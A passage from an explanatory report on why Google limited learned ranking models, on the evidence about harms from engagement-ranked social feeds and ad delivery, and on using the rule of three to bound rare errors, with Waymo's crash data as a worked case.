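Because of the logarithm, doubling x₁ always adds the same amount to T, whatever the other signals are. Each signal's effect on the ranking is also monotonic, so increasing the signal always pushes a page in the same direction. An internal debugging tool lists the ten results, each with its score on every top-level signal and a total called Final IR (for "information retrieval"), and lets an engineer compare any two.

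Suppose a search engine ranks pages by the sum of three scores. Suppose also that a content farm, a site that publishes masses of cheap articles to attract search traffic, outranks a specialist's page.

| Page | Topicality | Quality | Clicks | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content farm | 5.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 6.5 |
| Specialist | 4.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 6.3 |

The engineer can see that the farm wins on topicality and clicks despite its poor quality score. Increasing the weight on quality by half brings the farm's total to 6.75 and the specialist's to 7.0, which puts the specialist first. The change affects other queries too, but predictably, since no page can fall below a lower-quality page it used to outrank. A deep network has no single weight for quality. Its developers can retrain it on more examples of good pages, but they can't tell in advance which other results will move.

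Content farms were a problem for Google. According to Kim, they paid students 50 cents an article and produced thousands of articles on each topic, and Kim started the page quality team around the time they appeared.

These notes should be treated with some caution. The participants listed for Kim's call were Kim, an in-house Google lawyer, two lawyers from the firm that defended Google at trial, an academic expert and several consultants. Google was resisting proposals to make it share search data with competitors, and Kim said repeatedly that Google's signals had been hard to develop but would be easy to copy from that data. A signal that is just a curve and a threshold fits this argument well. However, evidence from before the lawsuit, including Norvig's account and a 2019 internal presentation, also shows the preference for readable parts.

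### RankBrain and DeepRank

According to that presentation, Google was not turning ranking over entirely to deep learning, because deep learning was "still a black box", and Google had various protections to limit the model. Prosecutors asked Pandu Nayak, the company's top search quality executive, about the slide in testimony recorded in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023). Nayak agreed with it and said that handing the whole function to such systems would be risky for anyone, because they would be very hard to control.

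Google began using deep learning in search in 2015, with RankBrain. It represents words and phrases as lists of numbers, called vectors, and gives similar vectors to phrases with similar meanings. It can therefore estimate which familiar phrases mean roughly the same thing as an unfamiliar one. According to Claims Journal's *Google Turns Web Search Over to Artificial Intelligence Machines* (2015), RankBrain helped with the 15% of daily queries that Google had never seen before, and within a few months it was the third most important of the hundreds of signals used to rank results.

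The search team had feared catastrophic errors on these unfamiliar queries. RankBrain's success suggests that the fear, at least in its general form, was exaggerated, but the published evidence is fairly thin. Google reported that when its engineers guessed which page its own search technology would rank first, they were right 70% of the time, while RankBrain was right 80% of the time. This test measured how well each could predict Google's existing rankings, not whether those rankings were right. MarTech's *What's Next, As Google's Head Of Search Leaves* pointed out in 2016 that Google had given only two or three examples of RankBrain at work, and that RankBrain seemed to interpret queries more than it ranked pages.

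Another model, RankEmbed, gives the fear more support. It places queries and pages in the same vector space and ranks pages by how close they are to the query. According to the U.S. Department of Justice notes of Nayak's call, it is extremely fast and good on common queries but can do poorly on rare ones. So some learned models handle unfamiliar queries better than others.

Google also limited what these systems could do. Nayak testified that the index first produces tens of thousands of matching pages, and the traditional signals reduce them to a few hundred. Deep learning mostly works on that smaller set, and RankBrain adjusts the scores of only the top 20 or 30, partly because it takes too much computation to run on thousands of pages. This also limits the harm RankBrain can do if it goes wrong, since it could put the twentieth-best page first but couldn't bring up a page that the earlier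 stages rejected. RankEmbed is less restricted because it adds a few pages of its own to the initial set.

DeepRank, which uses a language model called BERT, came later. Engineers found that they could break its output into components resembling the traditional signals, and that combining the two worked better. Kim mentioned a version called eDeepRank, meant to make these components more transparent, but admitted to knowing little about the details. Google's engineers were evidently willing to do extra work to keep a deep model readable.

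### Testing the explanations

Microsoft's Bing had used learned ranking since at least 2009, while Google still relied on a hand-tuned model as recently as 2011, according to Towards Data Science's *When to use a machine learned vs. score-based search ranker*. Frédéric Dubut, of Bing's ranking team, is quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing* as saying that the goal was to rank pages as people would if they followed Bing's guidelines. At the scale of the web, this meant generalising as much as possible, which he thought modern machine learning did very well. Bing's team therefore expected learning to help with the variety of queries that had worried Google's team.

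Kim thought Google's approach was a big advantage because Microsoft's complex learned functions were hard to fix. But Kim was describing a competitor's system, and Bing's smaller market share doesn't show which method is better. Google also paid billions of dollars a year to be the default search engine on browsers and phones. *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* (Alba and Nylen, 2023) reports that, according to the Justice Department, Google had 16 times as much data as its nearest competitor.

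Norvig's charge of hubris is partly testable. Singhal had rewritten the original ranking algorithm himself, but he also approved RankBrain's full launch in early 2015. In 2016 Google replaced him with John Giannandrea, its head of machine learning. If pride in the old formula had been the main obstacle, Google should have handed ranking over to learned models soon afterwards. Deep learning did spread, but the 2019 slide and Nayak's 2023 testimony show that Google still refused to let it do all the ranking. Pride may have delayed the change, but it can't explain why Google kept these limits after replacing Singhal.

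The lack of a good target better explains why Google treated search differently from advertising. A click on an advertisement brings in money, whereas a click on a search result may only mean that the title was misleading. In his slides, Singhal called clicks "incredibly noisy" and estimated that spammers could earn $12.5 million a day by manipulating search results. Clicks also depend on position. Nayak described an early signal based on how often people clicked a link when Google displayed it. For "currency conversion", a reasonable page in first place would collect clicks because it was first, even if the page below it was better. The signal would then keep it there, so a Google engineer had to correct for position.

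Google judges its ranking by a score based on human raters' assessments, using test sets of around 15,000 queries. An internal document warned that a model could score very well without impressing users, because a rater has a few minutes to understand a topic that the user may have known for years. Nayak replied that improvements in the score did correlate with heavier use of search overall. If he is right, the score was a decent target on average. Norvig's learned model had already matched the hand-built formula on the company's metrics, so the search team must have cared about something that the metrics missed.

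### What slow repair adds to the cost

Ease of repair fits this gap best. A ranking fault does harm on every affected search until someone fixes it, so its cost is

n × h × T,

where n is the number of affected searches per day, h is the harm per search and T is the number of days until the fix. Suppose a fault affects 100,000 searches a day and wastes a cent's worth of each user's time. It costs $2,000 if engineers fix it in two days and $30,000 if they need a month to find the cause, retrain the model and test it. With 50 such faults a year, slow repair costs an extra $1.4 million.

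That is only about 0.002 cents per search at 200 million searches a day, so even a tiny improvement in quality would justify the expense. In 2008, though, the learned model offered almost no improvement on Google's measures, so the hand-built system could have won by being modestly easier to repair. When deep learning later offered more, Google adopted it within limits. This is an inference, since none of Google's witnesses gave such a calculation, but it reconciles the refusal with the later change.

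The harm done by a bad result also varies widely between searches. In court, Nayak described someone on a phone who wants a map of Bank of America cash machines and gets the bank's home page first. They have to scroll down a little, which he said was "not that big a loss". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise counts web search among the best uses of machine learning, because no single decision carries high stakes. But Google also had to deal with reports that the top result for "did the Holocaust occur" came from a Holocaust denier. Each day that a fault like that goes unfixed does serious harm, and it matters much more that engineers can see which signal caused it.

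Rolling back to an earlier version limits the damage from faulty advertising models, but it fixes only faults that a new release introduced. When spammers find a new trick or a denialist site gains links, earlier versions of the search ranking have the same weakness, so someone has to understand the ranking well enough to change it.

Hand-built formulas also become hard to understand, which weakens Kim's case for them. Drawing on work at Bing from 2007 to 2013, Dandekar's *Do Search Engine Algorithms Get More Complicated Over Time?* describes long periods in which small improvements complicate a ranking system, until engineers replace a tangle of rules with a learned model and the system becomes simpler again. According to the Towards Data Science comparison, even a good engineer may need months to learn an old hand-tuned ranker. It also describes a compromise: most search engines with learned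 ranking keep a few manual controls, such as blacklists and forced rankings, to correct the worst mistakes from outside the model. These controls fix a known bad result quickly but leave its cause in place, so similar queries may still go wrong.

### Starting with SafeSearch

Nikola Todorovic, the director of software engineering who leads Google's SafeSearch team, gave a similar account in May 2026 on the company's podcast, *Search Off the Record*. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Shares Insight On Black Box AI Models In Search*, he said complex models were difficult to deploy across search because engineers don't always understand what happens inside them. This makes faults harder to trace, particularly when the surrounding systems change or someone has to replace the model.

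SafeSearch, which filters explicit results, was one of the first places where Google could use machine-learned models, because the team could isolate them from the main ranking. A separate classifier examines an image or video and produces one signal, such as how explicit it is. If the classifier makes errors, engineers can work on it without affecting the rest of search.

A SafeSearch mistake isn't obviously less harmful than a ranking mistake. A child who sees a pornographic image is harmed more than an adult who scrolls past the wrong bank page. If Google had introduced learned models strictly in order of harm per error, it might well have started elsewhere. Instead, it started where a fault would stay contained and engineers could replace the faulty part. This reduces T and keeps n from growing, but does not change h.

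Google's newer search products still depend on the older systems. Todorovic described AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the results, as a layer on top of retrieval and ranking that remain "the old school". AI Mode, Google's conversational search, also uses search but has more infrastructure of its own. In the same month, Michigan Public (2026) reported one of the biggest updates to Google search in 25 years, including a search box that accepts long questions, pictures and files. Nayak had said in January 2025 that Google was rethinking its search system from the ground up, with a larger role for language models in retrieval and ranking. If those models replace the traditional signals, engineers will need another way to find out why a bad page ranked first.

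## Were errors in ranking and recommendation as cheap as they looked?

An advertising company that prices a wrong impression at a fifth of a cent counts its own lost revenue, but not any harm to the person who saw the advertisement or to someone who should have seen it and didn't. It also treats each impression as a separate event, although a single model chooses them all. These omissions matter most for social media feeds, where a model chooses many posts for the same person every day.

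### How small errors become expensive

Suppose a feed has a billion daily users, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per day of coming to serious harm because of something it recommended. The feed then seriously harms about 1,000 people a day, or 365,000 a year. If each user sees 100 recommendations a day, only one in 100 million does serious harm, so almost any sample of recommendations would look safe.

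At a fifth of a cent per recommendation, the feed earns $200 million a day and breaks even if each case of serious harm costs $200,000. At $10,000 per case, the harm costs 5% of revenue, and at $1 million it costs five times revenue. The error rate is the same at all three figures, so whether the feed is worth running depends on the cost per case, which click records don't contain.

The company doesn't pay most of that cost. If a case does $1 million of harm but costs the company only $1,000 in lost business and bad publicity, the company loses $1 million a day while the total harm is $1 billion a day. Economists call the part that falls on other people an external cost. A company that counts only its own costs in the rule B > e × C will keep such a feed, however accurately it estimates e.

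Errors in a feed are also correlated. A change to the ranking can reach every user at about the same time, and a user whose interests the model has predicted wrongly gets the same kind of mistake repeatedly. If the model learns from viewing time, these repeated mistakes can become more frequent without any single recommendation looking like a serious mistake. Suppose 5% of the videos in a teenager's feed are about loneliness, and she watches them for 20% longer than other videos because they upset her. If each day's mix is proportional to the previous day's viewing time, the ratio of these videos to all others rises by a factor of 1.2 a day. Their share reaches 40% after two weeks and 93% after a month. Feeds can limit repetition and teenagers get bored, so the growth would probably stop well before that.

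An A/B test could easily miss harms of this kind. A two-week test with 1% of users in each arm covers 10 million people, or 140 million user-days, per arm. By the sample-size formula for click rates, detecting a 10% rise in a one-in-a-million daily harm takes 1.6 billion user-days per arm. The company could adopt a change that harms another 100 people a day and see no clear sign of it, even if it recorded every case. A harm that takes a year to develop wouldn't show up in a two-week test of any size.

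### What engagement ranking selects

Many feeds rank posts by predicted engagement. In April 2023, for example, Twitter's model predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet, reposting it or lingering on it for at least two minutes. This assumes that people engage with what they want to see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption with 806 Twitter users in February 2023.

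A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each participant. For comparison, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that participant followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. They also made readers feel worse about their opponents, by 0.17. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average tweet chosen by the algorithm would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones and have a worse effect on feelings towards opponents than about 57% of them. These differences are small to moderate, but the algorithm chose tweets for hundreds of millions of people.

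Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Engineers relying on those tests would have counted the political selection as part of a success, even though readers said they wanted less of it.

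Milli and colleagues also tried ranking each person's roughly 20 tweets by what that person wanted to see. This reduced anger and partisanship, but mostly by removing tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. The study is limited because its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and because the researchers asked about immediate reactions, which may not have lasted.

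### Do feeds change political attitudes?

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) altered people's real feeds on X (formerly Twitter) to look for effects that outlast the moment of reading. The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer of 2024, before the presidential election. *Science* published a later version in 2025.

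A language model scored every political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. On average, flagged posts made up about a tenth of a feed. Participants used their feeds normally for three days. For the next week, a browser extension moved flagged posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

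The day after the experiment, participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, but two effects of similar size in opposite directions are more convincing than either alone. Piccardi and colleagues equate each with roughly three years of change in American attitudes, which makes a shift of about two degrees in 100 sound rather large. A survey taken one day later also can't show whether the shift lasted. Anger and sadness changed by about four or five points while people were using the feed, but the later survey found no significant difference in either.

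Neither change had a significant effect on engagement. People who saw fewer hostile posts opened X 1.49 times a day, compared with 1.53 in their control group. That 2.6% gap could easily be chance, so a platform might be able to show less hostility without losing much engagement, but the study was too small to rule out a loss that a large company would care about. If the effect on engagement is negligible, a company that watches only engagement would have no warning that its feed was changing how people felt about one another.

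The main evidence on the other side is *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), a study that gave a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, while those on Facebook saw less uncivil content. The chronological feed did not significantly change users' political knowledge or polarisation.

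Two companion experiments gave similar results. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues reduced the content people saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. According to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), they found no measurable effect on eight attitudes chosen in advance. Another team removed reshared posts, which cut untrustworthy news sources from 6.2% to 2.5% of what people saw, but polarisation again stayed the same.

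For part of this period, however, Facebook was not running its usual algorithm. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company made 63 emergency changes to the feed around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. It estimates that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by around 24% during an overlapping period. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content on the algorithmic feed than on the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop, and the two measures were comparable, the usual algorithm would have shown only about 22% less. The attitude results are less directly affected, but they too compare the chronological feed with an unusually restrained algorithm.

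The experiments conflict less than they seem to. A chronological feed changes many things at once, and the benefit of seeing less abuse may have offset the harm of seeing more unreliable news. Piccardi and colleagues changed one kind of content and measured the effect almost immediately. None of these experiments can measure how ranking affects a whole society. If politicians write angrier posts because the algorithm rewards such posts, both the treatment and control groups see them, so comparing the groups does not reveal their effect.

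### Who sees a job advertisement

Advertising systems can also harm people who never see the advertisement. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali et al., 2019) studied how Facebook decides who sees an advertisement within the audience the advertiser has chosen. It found that the advertiser's budget and the advertisement's content both skewed delivery, even with highly inclusive targeting. With identical target audiences, the study's advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, while those for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85% female. The study also found skewed delivery of housing advertisements.

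An auction can produce a large skew from a modest difference in click rates. Suppose an employer bids $1 per click, and the model correctly predicts that men have a 2% chance of clicking and women a 1% chance. The advertisement's rank score is then 2 cents for men and 1 cent for women. If the best rival advertisement scores 1.5 cents for everyone, all of the men and none of the women see the job. At a bid of $2, both groups would see it. Even at $1, the predictions are correct and each impression goes to the advertisement with the higher expected revenue. But a woman who would have applied loses the opportunity, and there is no record of the loss because she never had the chance to click.

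In June 2022, Facebook's parent company, Meta, settled a housing discrimination case brought by the US Justice Department. It paid $115,054, then the maximum civil penalty under the Fair Housing Act, and agreed to retire a tool for finding people who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. It also had to build a system that compares the people who have seen a housing advertisement with the wider eligible audience, and adjusts delivery when the two differ by sex or estimated race. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the difference by sex to 10% or less for 91.7% of these advertisements, and the difference by estimated race to 10% or less for 81%.

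Meta said it would extend the system to job and credit advertisements. The court's oversight was due to run until June 2026. In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, which challenge unequal outcomes without proof of intent. That legal theory best fits an unintended skew, so Meta now has less reason to fear another such federal case. Still, the settlement shows that engineers can measure and reduce harm to third parties once someone requires it.

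### Facebook in Myanmar

In August 2017, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. There is good evidence that the army and nationalist groups used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya. In 2018, the United Nations fact-finding mission reported that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hate, in a country where most users treated it as the internet. The mission called the company's response slow and ineffective. Later that year, Facebook accepted that it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence.

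These findings concern what Facebook hosted and failed to remove. Amnesty International went further in *The Social Atrocity* (2022), arguing that Facebook's algorithms actively amplified anti-Rohingya content. It cited leaked documents in which employees connected engagement ranking with the spread of hate speech. Rohingya refugees made similar allegations in lawsuits.

Amplification is plausible, since Milli and colleagues later found that Twitter's algorithm favoured hostile tweets, but their participants were Americans using a different platform. The UN mission asked for an independent examination of how far Facebook posts had led to violence, and regretted that the company couldn't supply data on hate speech for Myanmar. Without a comparison between the ranked feed and an alternative, nobody can say how much of the harm the optimiser caused. A chronological feed would also have carried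 the army's posts. Still, even a small contribution to violence on this scale would outweigh a vast number of wasted impressions.

### The trials over young users

American courts have begun to hold companies financially liable for some of these harms. Juries found against Meta in New Mexico on 24 March 2026 and against Meta and YouTube in Los Angeles the next day, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026).

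The New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty, as Morris reports in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*. A judge later found that Meta had contributed to a youth mental health crisis. The Pulse of NH's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction case* (2026) reports that the judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million and change its apps. Meta said it would appeal.

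The Los Angeles jury found both companies negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who blamed their platforms for her depression and anxiety. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that a judge refused to overturn the verdict in June. The companies appealed in July, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

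A federal trial in Oakland ended without a verdict in August when Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years. Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states* says the agreement, which needs court approval, covers every state except New Mexico and Florida. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Anadolu's *What will change for teens after Meta's landmark settlement?* puts the guaranteed amount at about $12.7 billion, with the rest depending on whether rival platforms adopt similar protections and payment terms.

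A second Los Angeles trial never got past jury selection. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reports that Meta settled with both teenage plaintiffs in October, and Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap, the last defendant, settled in November. About 9,800 personal injury cases are still pending. A New Mexico judge imposed a $25 billion penalty on Meta in October, but that case concerned misleading statements about privacy and hate speech, and Meta said it would appeal.

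None of these outcomes isolates the effect of ranking. The plaintiffs objected to infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and visible "like" counts as well as personalised recommendations, so a verdict against the whole design doesn't show how much harm each part caused. A settlement also reflects legal costs and the risk of losing, and observers had expected four of the states to seek nearly $200 billion in penalties.

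The August agreement mostly limits how long teenagers use the apps. Users under 18 can spend a combined two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram unless a parent allows more, and Meta will block most of both apps overnight by default. Teenagers will be able to choose a chronological feed, but Meta can keep its personalised ranking. The guaranteed payments average $1.27 billion a year, about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. A company could treat that as an ordinary business expense, although further verdicts might make the total much larger.

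### Recommenders as a systemic risk

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to look for systemic risks. These are harms that a service as a whole may do to the public, for example to elections, fundamental rights or the wellbeing of minors, so European regulators don't have to prove what caused one person's illness.

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes the two main duties. Article 34 requires a platform to assess how its recommender's design and functioning may create or worsen such risks, and Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them. A platform can therefore break the law by failing to assess a risk properly, even if nobody has counted the people harmed. This approach suits harms that a short A/B test would miss.

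On 6 November 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had failed in both duties. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" effect, in which the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the algorithm recommends. The Commission considers this potentially harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults.

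The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal and test its algorithm regularly, according to Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*. In the loneliness example, ignoring viewing time would stop the growth, because the teenager's longer viewing would no longer affect the next day's feed. But the model would have less to learn from, because people watch many more videos than they rate. The experiment on Twitter also suggests that a feed built on stated preferences might show people less from their political opponents.

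TikTok called the Commission's statements fundamentally inaccurate. It had also rejected a preliminary finding in February about infinite scrolling and other "addictive" features (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover. ByteDance reportedly hoped for turnover of as much as $186 billion in 2025, which would mean a maximum fine of about $11 billion.

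### Content, users or ranking?

Varshney and Alemzadeh set harms of this kind aside as delayed and hypothetical. Delay makes a harm harder to prove, but not smaller. Some are also immediate. The participants on X felt angrier while reading, and someone who doesn't see a job advertisement may miss out on the job that week.

The 2023 experiments are a stronger objection, because they are evidence against the claim that feed algorithms are a main cause of political polarisation, at least over a few months in a country that was already divided. They are much weaker evidence about rare harms, because an average attitude score changes very little when a few people are badly harmed. If a harm occurred once per million user-days, a three-month experiment with 20,000 people would include about two cases.

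Users also seek out harmful content. Milli and colleagues cite studies of YouTube in which people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, so demand may explain some of the viewing that critics had blamed on recommendations. This is a good reason not to blame the algorithm for everything in a feed, but the decision to deploy it depends on how what people see would differ under another ranking. The experiments on Twitter and X compared rankings in this way, and in both the ranking affected how people felt about their opponents. On Facebook, however, switching to a chronological feed raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds, so abandoning algorithmic ranking would not necessarily reduce the harm.

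Nobody has published a comparable experiment that isolates ranking's effect on the teenagers in the lawsuits or on the violence in Myanmar. A platform could study the effect on its current users by giving a random group a different ranking for a year or two and tracking their health as well as their clicks. Outsiders can change what a few thousand volunteers see in a browser, but anything larger requires the company's cooperation. Michael Wagner, the academic who monitored the 2020 election studies, judged them rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence. Bagchi and colleagues could estimate the effect of the emergency changes only because Meta had shared data on the links people viewed. When they published in 2024, Facebook had not updated that dataset for two years.

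## How much evidence does it take to show that a costly error is rare enough?

If an experiment is expected to include about two cases of a rare harm, there is still about a 14% chance that it includes none. A system may therefore be harmful even if no cases appear, and the number of trials determines how high its failure rate could plausibly be.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system makes n independent decisions, each with the same probability p of a serious error. The chance that none of them goes wrong is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

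(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n.

By what statisticians call the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the error rate after 100 decisions without an error is about 3%. A system with a higher rate would produce that record less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 100 decisions can't show that.

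A single error raises the bound to about 4.7 / n, so the tester needs 58% more trials to support the same claim. A system's true error rate also has to be well below the limit for the system to have a good chance of finishing the test without an error. That chance is 5% if the rate is exactly at the limit, 22% at half the limit, and 74% at a tenth of the limit.

The rule also assumes that someone notices every error. If testers notice only half of them, a clean record over 1,000 decisions is no stronger evidence than a clean record over 500 decisions where testers would have noticed every error.

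### Evidence and cost

Let t be the largest expected loss per decision that a company will tolerate, and C the cost of an error. The error rate must then be no higher than t / C. Putting this into the rule of three gives the number of error-free trials needed:

n = 3 × C / t.

For a fixed tolerance, the evidence needed grows in proportion to the cost of an error. The illustrative figures below use a tolerance of a tenth of a cent.

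| Cost of one error | Highest tolerable error rate | Error-free trials needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0.01 | 1 in 10 | 30 |
| $10 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| $10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| $10 million | 1 in 10 billion | 30 billion |

A site that shows a billion advertisements a day completes 30 trials in a few thousandths of a second, but it would need a month to complete 30 billion. Few systems that can do $10 million of damage make decisions anywhere near that often.

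A tolerance of a tenth of a cent is sensible for an advertisement but too strict for a hospital, where a correct decision is worth much more. If the tolerance equals the benefit per decision, n is three divided by the break-even error rate. Suppose a hospital alarm saves $2 per patient in staff time, and a missed deterioration costs $9,800. The hospital then needs 3 × 9,800 / 2, or 14,700 patients without a miss, which is feasible. The evidence needed to rule out a costly error is impractical only when the error's cost is large relative to the benefit of each decision.

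Testing can itself do harm. A system whose error rate is at the limit will make three errors on average in 3C / t trials, and those errors will cost 3C in total. That is three cents for the cheapest errors in the table and $30 million for the most expensive.

### 275 million miles

The death rate from human driving is unusually well measured. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the American research organisation RAND, uses figures from 2013, when 32,719 people died on US roads. Americans drove almost 3 trillion miles that year, so there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

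The cost formula gives the same answer. If a death costs $10 million, deaths in ordinary driving cost 10.9 cents per mile. With that as the tolerance, n is 3 × $10 million / $0.109, or 275 million miles. The $10 million cancels out because it appears in both the cost of an error and the tolerance. The number is so large because human drivers rarely kill anyone in a given mile.

Testing for more common outcomes takes far less driving. Showing that the cars match the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles would take 3.9 million miles without an injury. For reported crashes, it would take 1.6 million miles without a crash.

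These figures assume a perfect record. Real cars will have accidents, and Kalra and Paddock calculate how far they would have to drive to show that they are safer than human drivers. If the cars' true death rate were 20% below the human one, a test with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement would take about 11 billion miles. Over that distance, there would be about 124 deaths with human drivers and about 99 with driverless cars. Chance could easily move the second number by ten in either direction, so the gap of 25 is only just large enough to be convincing. Demonstrating a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years for the fleet of 100 cars.

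Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale. They recommended adding simulations, tests of particular scenarios and pilot studies, along with regulations designed to change as evidence came in. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it might be impossible to gauge safety accurately until a great many driverless cars were already on the roads. If so, somebody would have to allow the cars onto the roads on weaker evidence and use the number of deaths that followed to judge how safe they were.

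### Waymo's record

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, with trained operators on board. The project became Waymo, which now runs a driverless taxi service. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its number of crashes with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance.

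| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 440 | about 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |

Chance can't explain differences this large. Even allowing for luck, the expected number of serious crashes over this distance would be at most about eight, against 58 for human drivers. But the result depends on the figure for human drivers, which is an estimate.

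Waymo builds its baseline for human drivers from police records for the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and counting only passenger vehicles. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense areas usually have more crashes. It also counts the vehicles involved rather than the crashes themselves. The average US crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing the number of crashes by everyone's mileage would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

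Police don't hear about every crash, so Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes using a federal estimate that 32% go unreported. If the adjustment divides the police count by 0.68, removing it would reduce Waymo's advantage from 82% to about 74%, which is a meaningful change but still leaves a large advantage.

The comparison also depends on which human drivers are included. The baseline includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and people in old cars. That suits a city that wants to know how Waymo changes the danger on its streets, but a sober passenger deciding whether to drive or take a Waymo needs a stricter baseline. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than newer models driven by people and 92% fewer than human-driven vehicles in general. The age of human-driven cars therefore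 explains little of the gap. No comparable figures exist for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reported its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Researchers read the incident reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64 for driverless Waymos. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower than the rate for people, very close to the company's own figure. According to the abstract of the IIHS paper, the driverless cars were also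 unlikely to be the striking vehicle or the main contributor to a crash.

Waymo's crash rate varied by city. It was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. Waymo reports a 90% reduction for San Francisco, but that figure is for injury crashes over a longer period and includes Waymo's adjustment for dense districts. Because of these differences, neither figure refutes the other, but they give quite different impressions of how Waymo performs in the city.

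IIHS was more worried about the monitoring system. US companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage. Outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates, so a regulator can't use even the rule of three to check them.

### What the mileage says about deaths

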